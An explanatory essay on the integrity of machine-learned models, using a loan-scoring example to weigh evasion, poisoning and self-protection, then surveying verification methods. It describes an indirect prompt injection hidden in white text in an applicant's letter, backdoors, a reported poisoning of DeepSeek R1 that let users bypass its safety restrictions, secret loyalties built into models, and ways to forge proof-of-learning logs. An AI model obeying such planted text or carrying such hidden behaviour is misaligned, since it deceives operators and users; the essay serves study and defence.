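# The integrity of machine-learned models: when is altering your own data an attack?

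## Who can change what a model sees?

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program by fitting it to examples. The resulting program, called a model, takes in data and produces a judgement, such as that an email is spam, that a face belongs to a particular employee or that a borrower will probably repay. Anyone who can change the data may be able to change the judgement, and that often includes the people being judged. Adversarial machine learning, the field of computer security that studies this, describes it in terms of attackers and defences. Those terms fit much of what the field studies, but people also disguise their faces from cameras, add noise to the profiles that advertisers keep on them and alter their photographs before posting them, often to protect themselves. Telling an attack from self-protection starts with knowing who can change which data, and when.

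### A loan-scoring model

A bank wants to know which applicants will repay a loan. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) describes the aim of such screening as discriminating between good-type and bad-type borrowers. The bank's record of each past loan includes features, which are facts it knew when the borrower applied, such as income, existing debts and late payments. The record also includes a label, which is whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. During training, an algorithm searches these records for a rule that maps the features to the labels with as little error as possible. During prediction, which many papers call inference, the bank applies the finished rule to a new applicant whose outcome nobody knows yet.

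Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, treat most models as functions of two things: the features x and a set of adjustable numbers θ, the parameters. In training, the algorithm looks for the θ that makes the average error over the n past cases as small as it can:

(1/n) × Σ loss(h(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here h is the model, yᵢ is the label of case i, and the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label. After training, θ stays fixed and only x changes from one applicant to the next.

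A toy version with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose the model has two features and produces a score, which the bank reads as a percentage chance of repayment:

score = 100 − 80 × (share of income that goes on debt) − 10 × (late payments in the past two years)

The parameters are 100, 80 and 10. The bank lends at 60 or above. An applicant who spends 0.4 of her income on debt and has paid late once scores 100 − 32 − 10 = 58, so the bank turns her down.

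A loan officer could have written a rule of this form by hand, but could not have known that a late payment should subtract ten points rather than five. Training extracts that information from past loans. With hundreds of features, or with photographs, nobody could write even the form of the rule. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, an essay explaining the field to lawyers and policymakers, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) recall that scientists working on faces once tried to specify by hand which regions matter for identity. In deep learning, where a model processes its input through many layers, training adjusts each layer to fit the data, but nobody can easily explain what a given layer is computing.

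A fitted rule also reflects accidental patterns in its examples. Calo and colleagues point out that a model that sees only blue flowers in training may learn that blue things are flowers, and a test on more blue flowers will not expose the mistake. More generally, Papernot and colleagues explain that the standard guarantees for learned models assume that the data at prediction come from the same distribution as the training data, and even then ensure only that the error is small on average. A model can be badly wrong on unusual inputs while its measured accuracy stays high. In most attacks, according to their analysis, somebody deliberately changes the data distribution, either in training or at prediction.

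### The parties and their data

The European Union's AI Act defines two of the parties around a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A plainer word for deployer is operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs the model and acts on its outputs, though the Act uses "operator" much more broadly to include importers and distributors. A user is whoever works with the system day to day. A data subject is a person whose data go into training or into a prediction, whether or not they chose to be involved with the system. Anyone else is a third party.

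If a software firm builds the loan model and sells it to the bank, the division might look like this.

| Party | In the loan example | Data within reach in training | Data within reach at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The software firm | All of it, including the choice of features and labels | None, unless the firm also hosts the model |
| Operator | The bank | Its own records of past loans, if the firm trains on them | Every application that comes in |
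| User | The loan officer | Nothing directly | Whatever the officer types into the form |
| Data subject | Past borrowers and new applicants | A borrower's own repayment history | An applicant's own form, documents and spending |
| Third party | A credit bureau, an employer, a stranger online | Records that the firm buys, and material that it collects from the web | The bureau's file, the employer's letter |

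Training is more open to outsiders than the firm's position in the top row suggests. Modern models need far more labelled examples than a research team can produce, so developers use data that strangers control. Calo and colleagues describe how developers download image search results, ask volunteers online to supply labels, or infer labels from what users do, such as the word a person types next on a phone.

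People can also change a model's data by changing their own behavior. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018), a paper on technologies people can use to counter systems that harm them, includes credit scoring as one of its cases. In it, people outside the bank alter what its model learns by taking out loans and repaying them. Each repaid loan is a true record that someone deliberately added to the training data.

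The two stages can also overlap. An application that the model scores today may become a training example next year, once the bank knows the outcome. Some models update themselves continuously, and Papernot and colleagues note that an adversary can slowly shift such a model just by submitting inputs.

### The vocabulary of attack

Security practitioners group the things that can go wrong with a system under three properties. For the loan model, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot learn its parameters or the personal records behind it. Papernot and colleagues use integrity to mean that no adversary can make the model produce outputs the adversary chooses, though the word has competing definitions for models learned from data. Availability means that the bank can get meaningful scores when it needs them.

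No system is secure against everyone, so security practitioners write a threat model, which states who might act against the system, what they can do, and which outcomes count as harm. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, divides what attackers can do into their capabilities and their knowledge. The capabilities are control over the training data, the labels, the inputs at prediction, and the model or its source code, and the more limited ability to send queries. A "white-box" attacker knows the whole system, including its parameters, while a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing about its inner workings but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. The bank's threat model might name a fraud ring that submits forged payslips, sees only acceptances and refusals,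 and does harm by getting loans that it will not repay.

The bank writes this document, so the bank decides what counts as harm. The document doesn't account for applicants whom the model wrongly refuses, except perhaps as adversaries. Kulynych and colleagues make a related complaint about research on algorithmic fairness. They argue that it assumes the service provider will fix problems, and so leaves out cases where the provider is uncooperative or is itself the adversary.

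A manipulation is any change someone makes to data in order to change what a model learns or outputs. The term does not imply wrongdoing. Three kinds recur in the literature.

Evasion means changing an input at prediction time without changing the model. The applicant who scored 58 could pay down a credit card the day before she applies and borrow the money back the day after. If the form now shows 0.35 of her income going to debt, she scores 100 − 28 − 10 = 62 and gets the loan. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model misjudges it. In images, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice.

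Poisoning changes the data from which the model will learn. If someone could add enough past borrowers who paid late and still repaid in full, training might set the penalty for a late payment at five points. The same applicant would then score 63 with her original form unchanged. Calo and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a start-up trains a model of creditworthiness partly on behaviour that internet users submit and rate, from risky to risk-averse. A group of teenagers submits thousands of pictures of skateboarding and rates every one as risk-averse. One of them, whose social media page is full of skateboards, gets a loan and later defaults. The teenagers did not break into any system, and the start-up had asked the public for ratings.

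Hidden instructions work on language models, which take in text and produce text. Suppose the bank has such a model summarise the letters applicants attach, and one applicant adds a line in white type on a white background telling it to recommend approval. The loan officer cannot see the line, but the model receives it with the rest of the letter. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack prompt injection if it exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt, the text in which a more trusted party, such as the application's designer, sets out the task. The injection is indirect if it arrives through an outside resource, such as a document, rather than through what the user types. The bank's case is indirect because the loan officer is the user and the line arrives in the applicant's letter.

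### A stop sign and a face

Calo and colleagues compare two manipulations that are hard to tell apart by their effect on the model. In the first, a hypothetical, an engineer at a driverless-car company discovers how to deface a stop sign so that the company's detector mistakes it for a speed limit sign, and she tells the founder. He takes his own fleet off the road and then defaces signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a stop sign and hits another vehicle, injuring a person. In the second, someone wears make-up that foils facial recognition, which she might do because she doesn't want cameras in a public place to identify her.

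The same technique can be used to alter a road sign or a person's own appearance. Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs, and another in which researchers printed spectacle frames that let the wearer escape a face recognition system or pass for someone else. In each case, the researchers found a pattern that pushes the model towards a wrong answer and put it in front of the camera, on paper or plastic, without changing the model's files. Both are evasion, and both count as attacks on integrity as Papernot and colleagues define the term, because the person gets an output they chose.

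The altered traffic sign is the field's standard example, but its importance is easy to overstate. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that designers of self-driving cars must handle undetected stop signs anyway, because detectors make mistakes on ordinary signs and a sign may be missing. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models against published methods for hiding signs from a detector. Of 30 combinations of sign, method and car, 28 had no effect, a success rate of under 7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent reported in the original papers. One likely reason is that commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so the stickers must fool the camera at every point of the approach. However,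 the attack worked every time against certain functions of certain cars, so the example is not fanciful.

The founder and the woman in make-up differ in their rights, their aims and whom they might harm, all of which lie outside the model. He has no right to alter a stop sign, as Calo and colleagues observe, whereas people have a right to put make-up on their own faces. He wants to damage a competitor, and the person hurt is someone in traffic, while she wants to go unrecognised, and if anybody loses by that it is whoever runs the camera.

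These differences do not always occur together. Calo and colleagues also imagine a shoplifter who wears the same sort of make-up in a grocery store. Staff and other shoppers see her as she is, but the store's recognition system misidentifies her as another person. She is still entitled to paint her own face, but her purpose is theft and the store bears the loss.

Altering a road can be a form of self-defence. Leonia, a New Jersey town beside a bridge into New York City, filled up at rush hour with drivers sent through it by the navigation app Waze. Kulynych and colleagues worked out which streets the town would need to slow down, with measures such as lower speed limits, speed bumps or stop signs, for the app to stop choosing the detour. By their estimate, Waze starts sending cars through Leonia when highway traffic slows to about 31 miles an hour, and this threshold would fall to 19 if the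 town could add up to 75 per cent to the time each street takes. In this case a public authority would be putting up signs to change a model's output, which would help its residents but take a short cut away from other drivers. The town's rights over its streets are still limited, and an earlier measure that closed the town to non-local traffic turned out to be illegal.

Researchers describe printed glasses both as an attack on face recognition and as a protection against it. Vassilev and colleagues cite people in glasses whom recognition systems misidentified in high-security settings, alongside the misread stop signs, as examples of how spectacularly attacks can make a model fail. Kulynych and colleagues list printed glasses among the ways people can protect themselves from face recognition. No one disputes what the glasses do to the model. If an attack is a manipulation that violates a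 security property to which someone is entitled, the dispute has to be about what the wearer violated and who was entitled to it.

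## What does integrity mean for a model learned from data?

Computer scientists first defined integrity in terms of permission. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, of the American research organisation MITRE, proposed a model for secure computer systems in which every program and piece of data has an integrity level, a grade of trustworthiness. Under his strictest policy, a program may not write to data above its level, so an unreliable program cannot corrupt reliable records. It also may not read data below its level, so a reliable program cannot act on unreliable information.

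In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses needed a different model, because they worried more about fraud and error than about espionage. In the Clark–Wilson model, staff can change important records only through well-formed transactions, procedures that take the records from one valid state to another. In double-entry bookkeeping, the classic example, a clerk who enters a payment must also enter a matching item in another account, and anyone can check that the books balance.

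The Biba and Clark–Wilson integrity models both need someone to decide in advance what is allowed. An administrator assigns Biba's integrity levels, and someone has to certify that each Clark–Wilson procedure keeps the records valid. Finding a violation then means comparing what happened with what the rules permit.

The loan applicant who pays down her credit card for a day to raise her score from 58 to 62 breaks no rule under either integrity model. She writes only on her own form, which nobody has graded as trustworthy. In Biba's model, the bank breaks the rule by letting a program that makes important decisions read data from a source of lower integrity. Clark and Wilson expected systems to take in outside data, but they required any procedure that receives it to either turn it into a valid record or reject it, whatever it contains. A payroll programmer can come close to meeting this requirement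 by rejecting any timesheet that claims more than 168 hours in a week. Nobody can do the same for the loan model, because that would require knowing the right score for every form that anyone might submit.

### Files, procedures and behaviour

The integrity of a learned model may mean any of three properties. Artefact integrity means that nobody has changed the model's files or training data without authorisation. An employee violates it by editing the bank's copy of the parameters so that a late payment lowers an applicant's score by five points instead of ten. Process integrity means that the provider trained the model, and the bank runs it, as the provider says. A software firm violates it by advertising a model as trained on ten years of loans when it used only two years. Behavioural integrity means that the model's outputs are right for its purpose.

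The classical approach also works for files and procedures, because someone can specify who may change a file and how training should be done. Cryptographic checks can show whether many of these rules were followed, but a model can pass them even if somebody planted a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) during training.

The applicant with the credit card leaves both of these properties intact. The parameters are still 100, 80 and 10 after she applies, and the bank runs the model exactly as the provider describes, on the form she submitted. Only the output can be wrong, and only if she is a worse risk than a score of 62 indicates. The same is true of the woman whose make-up foils a face recognition camera. Someone who alters her own photograph is also in this position when she posts it, because a provider who later collects the picture gets exactly the file she published.

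Disputes about people who change their own data are therefore about behavioural integrity, for which there is no list of authorised changes. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) points out that this is a demanding standard, because people expect a model's predictions to be correct even on inputs whose integrity nobody has verified. He gives the example of a medical insurer whose model sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, and low risk. If the insurer submits the records of a patient whose only complaint is short sight, the model still has to put her in one of those groups, even if it was trained perfectly and nobody has attacked it.

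### Three definitions and a face

Security researchers have defined attacks on a model's integrity in at least three ways. The oldest definition comes from work on spam filters and intrusion detectors. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in a paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define an integrity attack as one that produces false negatives, meaning that harmful inputs are classified as normal. A spammer who disguises the telltale words in a message is attacking integrity. If he instead sends the filter messages full of ordinary words, so that it learns to block legitimate mail, he causes false positives, which Huang and colleagues class as an attack on availability.

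Suppose a shop points a camera at its entrance and compares each face with a list of people it has banned. If a banned shoplifter gets in by wearing make-up, the system has produced a false negative, so by this definition she has attacked its integrity. Another customer, who has never been banned, wears the same make-up because she dislikes cameras. The system correctly reports no match, so she has not attacked its integrity. The definition works well here because the shop has a category of people it wants to keep out. It is much less clear how the definition applies to a camera that only records who walks down a street, unless its operator regards every unidentified pedestrian as an intruder.

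Papernot and colleagues use a broader definition, based on whether the attack produces outputs of the adversary's choosing. It covers both women, who chose not to be recognised and weren't. It also covers an impostor who gets through a locked door because the system mistakes her for an employee. Papernot and colleagues describe this kind of attack on face recognition as inducing false positives, whereas an intrusion detector that let her through would have produced a false negative. The terms differ only because the two systems count different outcomes as positive, so a count of false negatives means little unless the report also states what the system is meant to detect.

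Trying to get a particular output cannot be enough to make someone an attacker. A traveller who takes off her hat at a passport gate also changes her appearance to get the output she wants. The definition excludes her only because nobody considers her an adversary, and it gives no criterion for deciding who is an adversary.

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that suit the adversary. Under this definition, the traveller no longer counts as an attacker, because the gate is supposed to recognise her. The banned shoplifter still counts as one, and the customer who dislikes cameras still does not, because the shop intended only to find banned people.

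Suppose the shop now decides to keep a record of every customer's visits. The customer wears the same make-up as before, and the camera again fails to identify her. This time the system has failed to meet its objectives because of her deliberate act, so she has committed an integrity violation, though she may not know that the objectives have changed. The wording does not limit "intended objectives" to those that are lawful, or that the people in front of the camera have agreed to. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" in the EU's AI Act raises a similar difficulty, since it is unclear whose authorisation a person would need to put make-up on her own face.

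This is less of a fault in a taxonomy for security engineers than it would be in a moral theory, because engineers usually work for the operator and have to start from what the operator wants. But the NIST definition can establish at most that the customer frustrated the shop's aims, not that she did something wrong.

The definition also requires the act to be deliberate. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary inaccuracy outside their taxonomy, so a good borrower whom the loan model refuses by mistake has not suffered an integrity violation. Papernot and colleagues are less strict, and observe that accuracy and most other measures of a model's performance concern integrity. On that view, a model that often refuses good borrowers has an integrity problem even if nobody has tampered with a form.

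### The rule that nobody has written

All of these definitions depend on knowing what the model should have done. A payroll program's specification can define correct pay as hours times rate, less tax. A bank has no such formula for creditworthiness, and it cannot judge a model by the rule the model learned from past loans, because every output would then be correct by definition.

Papernot lists three things people informally want from a secure model: a correct implementation, correct predictions on all valid inputs, and no behavior beyond the task it was designed for. He concedes that nobody knows how to turn these wishes into precise requirements. Even the set of valid inputs is hard to specify. An engineer can define an image as a grid of numbers within a certain range, but most such grids look like static, and recognizing the ones that look like photographs is part of what the model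 is meant to learn.

Privacy is much better defined than integrity, a contrast Papernot also draws. Under differential privacy, a training procedure protects people if including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of every possible result by no more than a fixed factor. This definition compares the procedure with itself on two nearly identical datasets, so it can be stated without knowing whether a model's predictions are true. Behavioural integrity requires comparing the model with the world, and there are no labels for cases that nobody has examined yet.

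### Small changes as a substitute

Researchers have mostly got round this by using a substitute for correctness. They take an input x that the model classifies correctly, and look for an altered version x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and h(x′) ≠ h(x)

The first condition limits the size of the change to some small number ε, and the second requires the model's output to flip. Researchers assume that a tiny change cannot alter what a picture shows, so if the output flips, they can conclude that the model is wrong about x′ without asking anyone what x′ shows. They can measure the size of the change by counting the altered pixels (the ℓ0 norm), taking the straight-line distance between the two images as lists of numbers (ℓ2), or taking the largest change to any one pixel (ℓ∞).

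*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* reports that well over fifty papers on defences had adopted rules of this kind by 2018, and it sharply criticises the practice. A change can be large in any of these norms and still be hard to notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel alters almost every number in it, but hardly anybody would see the difference. A model that is secure against all changes smaller than ε may still fail on the shifted picture.

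Attackers also have little reason to keep their changes small. People who stream boxing matches illegally crop or re-film the picture to get past copyright detectors, and their viewers put up with it. In another of the paper's scenarios, a group banned from a building wants to get any one member past cameras and guards. The group can choose who goes and what disguise she wears, as long as she looks like a real person with her face mostly uncovered. Her disguised face doesn't have to stay close to any original image. The paper reports that a search for a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes found no compelling example.

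The substitute also fails in the opposite direction, because a small change can alter the correct answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A model that ignores all changes of that size will still classify the image as a 3, which is now wrong.

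Tramèr and colleagues tested a model that came with a mathematical guarantee. For 87 per cent of test images, it was certain to give the correct digit even if someone changed every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. The researchers altered images within that limit and asked people what digit they saw. They counted an alteration as successful if at least about 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new digit. The model agreed with the people on 60 per cent of the images altered by a program, but on only 12 per cent of those altered by hand, about as often as guessing among ten digits would. The guarantee held throughout, since the model's answers did not change, but it did not ensure that those answers matched what people saw in the altered images.

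Choosing a better ε does not solve this. If ε is small, the model can still fail on larger changes that don't change the digit, and if ε is large, the model must ignore some changes that turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models hardened against very small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss a real change of digit. They used MNIST, an easy task, because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, so the size of the effect on other tasks is uncertain.

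A better measure of distance would help, but they also prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the original problem. Suppose a measure always put two images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits. With one labelled example of each digit, you could then classify any new image without error by finding the nearest example. Anyone who could define exactly which changes are harmless would therefore already have a perfect classifier, and would not need the learned one.

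### One applicant under three formal definitions

The alternative is to put the truth into the definition, even if it is hard to observe. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers had been using three different definitions of a successful alteration, often without saying which. Write h(x) for the model's prediction on the original input and c(x) for the truth about it, and likewise h(x′) and c(x′) for the altered input. All three definitions start from h(x′), and they differ in what they compare it with:

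- prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the model gives a different answer than before;
- corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the model's answer is wrong about the original input;
- error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the model's answer is wrong about the altered input.

The applicant who reduces her debts raises her score from 58 to 62, which changes the model's prediction from default to repayment. Let x and x′ stand for her whole financial situation before and after the change. The model receives only two numbers describing that situation. Whether she has carried out a successful attack then depends on facts the bank does not have.

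| What is true of her | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would have repaid before, and will repay now | Attack | No attack | No attack |
| She would have defaulted before, and will default now | Attack | Attack | Attack |
| She would have defaulted before, but with less debt she will repay | Attack | Attack | No attack |
| She would have repaid before, but she cleared the card with a ruinous loan that the bank cannot see, and will default | Attack | No attack | Attack |

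The first row is the hardest case for anyone who equates a flipped output with an attack. The model was wrong about the applicant, and by changing her form she got the answer she should have had. In the third row she has become a better borrower, yet two of the definitions still count her change as an attack. Only the error-region definition depends on whether the bank ends up with a false belief about the applicant as she now is, and Diochnos and colleagues recommend it as the default.

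They also note that all three definitions agree when the model was right about the original input and the alteration leaves the truth unchanged. Altered images that look the same to people usually meet the second condition, which is why image researchers could get by without choosing a definition. When the conditions fail, the definitions can disagree even about a perfect model, where h and c are the same function. By one definition it cannot be attacked because it makes no errors, while by the other two it may look easy to attack because its answers change when the truth does.

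How secure a model appears can also depend on the definition. Diochnos and colleagues analyse rules that require every yes-or-no condition on a list to hold. To apply their formulas to lending, suppose that people repay exactly when three conditions hold, but the learned rule requires those three and seventeen others. If each condition is as likely to hold as not, it takes ten changes on average to change the rule's decision, so the rule looks robust. But it takes only about one and a half to reach a case that the rule gets wrong, where someone meets the three conditions that matter but is refused a loan for failing one of the others.

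Models can be vulnerable even under the error-region definition. For inputs made of n random bits, Diochnos and colleagues prove that if a model is wrong 1 per cent of the time, an adversary who can change roughly 1.17√n bits can make it wrong half the time. For 10,000-bit inputs, that is about 117 bits. They present the proof as a first step, and it does not cover photographs or loan applications, whose features are far from random.

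The larger, practical difficulty is that the error-region definition is typically impossible to measure, because researchers usually have no true labels for altered inputs. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes this and adopts the corrupted-instance definition instead. In lending, even the corrupted-instance definition can't be measured. The bank can wait to see whether the woman with a score of 62 repays, but it will never find out whether she would have repaid with her original debts.

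Faces are simpler in this respect because make-up does not change who someone is. If the camera recognised the woman without make-up and fails to with it, she has succeeded under every definition in the table. But c(x) represents only the right answer, and does not indicate whether the camera's operator was entitled to it.

### Features that work until someone changes them

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples often arise from patterns the model has learned from its data, rather than from a malfunction. These patterns, which they call non-robust features, predict the label well, but a slight alteration can destroy or reverse them. People cannot make sense of these features, and Ilyas and colleagues show that they are widespread in standard image datasets.

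*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, points out that the model has not merely memorised noise in its training set, since the same patterns help it on new, natural images. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different design because both have picked up the same useful pattern. These patterns may not be wholly beyond human perception, though. The paper notes that when people were shown adversarial images and asked which label a computer would choose, they guessed correctly well above chance for most of the images. The cause of adversarial examples is still in dispute, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them in its title to superposition, the packing of more features into a network than it has neurons.

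If Ilyas and colleagues are right, it is harder to say what has gone wrong when someone alters a fragile feature. Suppose people who apply for loans in the middle of the night default more often, and a bank's model gives some weight to the hour of application. The pattern is real, and the model was right to use it by the standard of its training, which was only to reduce error. An applicant who learns of the pattern and waits until morning changes her score without changing her finances. The model has still done what its makers trained it to do. They can say it misperformed only by appealing to a purpose they never put into the training, such as judging people on their ability to repay.

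Ilyas and colleagues similarly describe the mismatch as one between the notion of robustness that people specify and the geometry of the data. A bank that doesn't want its model to use the hour of application has to specify that. To do the same for every fragile feature, the bank would need a specification it doesn't have.

### A formal definition from 2026

Cryptographers have long turned vague ideas of security into exact ones, and some have recently tried to do the same for AI. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) define security as a game between a system and an adversary. Their framework covers language models, classifiers and agents (systems that act on a user's behalf).

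The game begins with training. Depending on her powers, the adversary may add material to the training data, inspect the finished model or query it. She then chooses a prompt and, if the rules allow, some of the surrounding context, such as a document for the model to read. The model produces a result. Finally, a test, φ, checks the prompt, context and result together. If the result is correct, useful and harmless, φ returns 1 and the adversary loses. Otherwise she wins, except in trivial cases, such as when she trains the model to say that elephants can fly and then asks it whether they can.

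Villa and colleagues measure the adversary's success against how the system performs when left alone. If the system passes the test with probability p when nobody interferes, her advantage is her chance of winning minus (1 − p). A system that fails 5 per cent of the time on its own and 60 per cent of the time against her gives her an advantage of 0.55. This separates how bad the model is from how much worse an adversary can make it, which the older definitions tend to conflate.

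All of this depends on the specification φ, which Villa and colleagues openly assume. They describe it as "not implementable", because no algorithm can decide in general whether an answer is correct, let alone useful. If someone asks when her next meeting is, "after your current one" is correct but useless. They show that a designer can split φ into parts and have one model propose answers while another filters them, and that the combination is secure if each model is secure for its own part. Someone still has to supply the specification for each part.

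They write that, without regulation, the developer or provider is in a unique position to decide what counts as true and ethical. If a provider wants its model to tell people that elephants can fly, a model that does so is meeting its objectives.

The shop's camera shows how much depends on the choice of φ. Let φ be the shop's test, under which a result is good if it names the customer correctly. The woman in make-up then wins the game, so she is an adversary in the technical sense. Now let φ be a test under which a result is good only if it does not name anyone who has not agreed to be identified. The camera passes this test when she wears her make-up, but fails it whenever it works as designed, even with no adversary present.

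## Can a model's integrity be verified?

A bank that buys its loan model from a software firm cannot check that every score is right, because nobody has a list of right scores. It can check narrower claims, such as that its copy of the model is the one the firm sent, or that the firm trained the model as it described. The simplest of these checks are reliable and take little computation. It is harder to check what happened during training or whether the model contains anything hidden, and there are proofs that no practical test can settle some of these questions.

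### Is this the right file?

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. If someone changes one parameter of the loan model from 10 to 5, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The firm can sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key, such as the bank, can then confirm that their file is the one the firm signed. The check takes little more time than reading the file once.

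In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on threats to the most advanced models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) worry about model swaps, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the legitimate one with it. They think hashes are the most promising defence. Developers would sign each saved version of a model and confirm its origin at every stage. They also want operators to compare running models with reference hashes periodically, and to require more than one person's approval before a new model goes into service.

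Hashes help much less during training, because the parameters change at every step and there is no fixed reference to compare them with. A developer could save the parameters before and after each step, along with the data and random numbers used, but Banerjee and Aarne expect that this would create major storage bottlenecks.

Hashes and signatures don't reveal poisoned training data if the poison was there before anyone computed them. Banerjee and Aarne rank such poisoning as a greater threat than direct tampering with parameters. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted malicious text in public code repositories. The language model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, and users could then get past the model's safety restrictions. A signature on the finished model would still have been valid. A signature also doesn't protect against the person who controls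 the key. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives might build a secret loyalty to themselves into a model, and that senior leaders can often override security controls.

### Is this the model that is running?

If the model stays on the firm's servers, the bank has no file to hash. Hardware attestation is meant for this situation. A chip maker builds a secret key into a processor. The processor hashes the software and the model it loads, then signs the result with that key. The bank compares the signed hash with the one it expects.

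Banerjee and Aarne want security standards to cover attestation of both the model and its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a language model. A malicious system prompt could contain the password for a backdoor, so a model that passes attestation might still be dangerous. They describe a hardware-enforced check on running models as an ideal, which suggests it is not yet routine.

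Attestation requires the bank to trust the chip maker and whoever protects the server from physical tampering. It also identifies a model but doesn't show how the firm made it.

### Did the training happen as described?

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed that trainers keep a log detailed enough for someone else to repeat parts of the training run. They intended the log for settling who owns a model after a theft and for checking the work of untrusted computers that share a training job. The trainer saves the parameters every k steps and records which examples went into each step, a hash of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step.

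A verifier starts from one saved version, Wₜ, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result, W′ₜ₊ₖ, with the version the trainer saved. The verifier accepts the log if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

for every stretch it checks, where d measures the distance between two sets of parameters. The tolerance δ is necessary because hardware and software introduce small random differences, so even an honest run does not repeat exactly.

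Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as training, so the verifier repeats only the Q largest updates in each epoch, or pass through the data. An update here is the change in the parameters between one save and the next. Suppose a run has 200 epochs of 400 steps, the trainer saves the parameters every 10 steps, and Q is 5. The verifier then repeats 10,000 of the 80,000 steps, an eighth of the work. The trainer has to keep 8,000 copies of the model, which take up eight petabytes if each copy is a terabyte.

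The verifier must also check the parameters that the training run started from. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen parameters were a random initialization. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test to check whether the starting parameters look like draws from the distribution the trainer names. If the run started from an existing model, they require a proof for that model too.

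The designers of proof-of-learning argued that forging a training log would take at least as much work as training honestly, but they had no formal security proof, and the claim stood for only about a year. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), including several of the scheme's designers, first re-examined an attack by Zhang and colleagues. That attack worked only if the forger could choose generous values for settings that the verifier controls. Fang and colleagues then found an attack that took much less work and did not have this limitation.

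The forger takes the stolen final parameters, picks a starting point, and saves versions along the straight line between them, spaced much more closely than δ. The forger then records a learning rate close to zero in the log. When the verifier repeats a stretch of training, the parameters hardly move, so the result is still within δ of the next saved version. The training examples in the log can be random, and the forger does no training. These logs passed even when the verifier repeated every update.

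A second attack works because the verifier checks only the largest updates. The forger includes five large, genuine updates in each epoch and fakes the rest. In tests on image classifiers, this always fooled a verifier who checked five updates per epoch.

Lowering the tolerance δ would catch more forgeries, but it would also reject honest trainers with noisy hardware. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a provably robust version of the scheme without a better theory of how deep learning finds its parameters. For example, nobody knows whether having the finished model reduces the computation needed to construct a genuine training path that ends there. Banerjee and Aarne suggest work on making training runs exactly repeatable, which would remove the need for a tolerance.

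Even an unforgeable log would prove only that the trainer ran the recorded steps on the recorded examples. It would still be valid if someone had mislabelled half of those examples.

### Proofs without repeating the work

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave the stated result without revealing its secret inputs. The bank could publish a cryptographic commitment to its parameters, which fixes them without disclosing them. It could then give the applicant a short proof that the committed model, applied to her form, produces a score of 58. She would learn nothing else about the parameters, but she could be sure that the bank had not used a harsher model for her. The prover first converts the model's calculations into exact arithmetic, so the check has no numerical tolerance that a forger could exploit.

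The difficulty with proving how a model was trained is the amount of computation required. Fang and colleagues say progress has been slow because training is hard to put into a form that suits cryptographic proofs. Using a finished model takes far less computation than training it, and proofs of its outputs have advanced further. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported proving a complete inference by a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about the same time to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that pace, the 80,000-step run in the earlier example would take more than two years to prove.

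### Testing a model through its answers

Customers who reach a model only through an API, a connection for sending queries and receiving outputs, usually get no proof of which model they are using. The provider might be serving a compressed version to save money. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) check for such changes by sending the same prompts to the API and to a reference copy of the model, then testing whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. Of the 31 commercial services they tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published.

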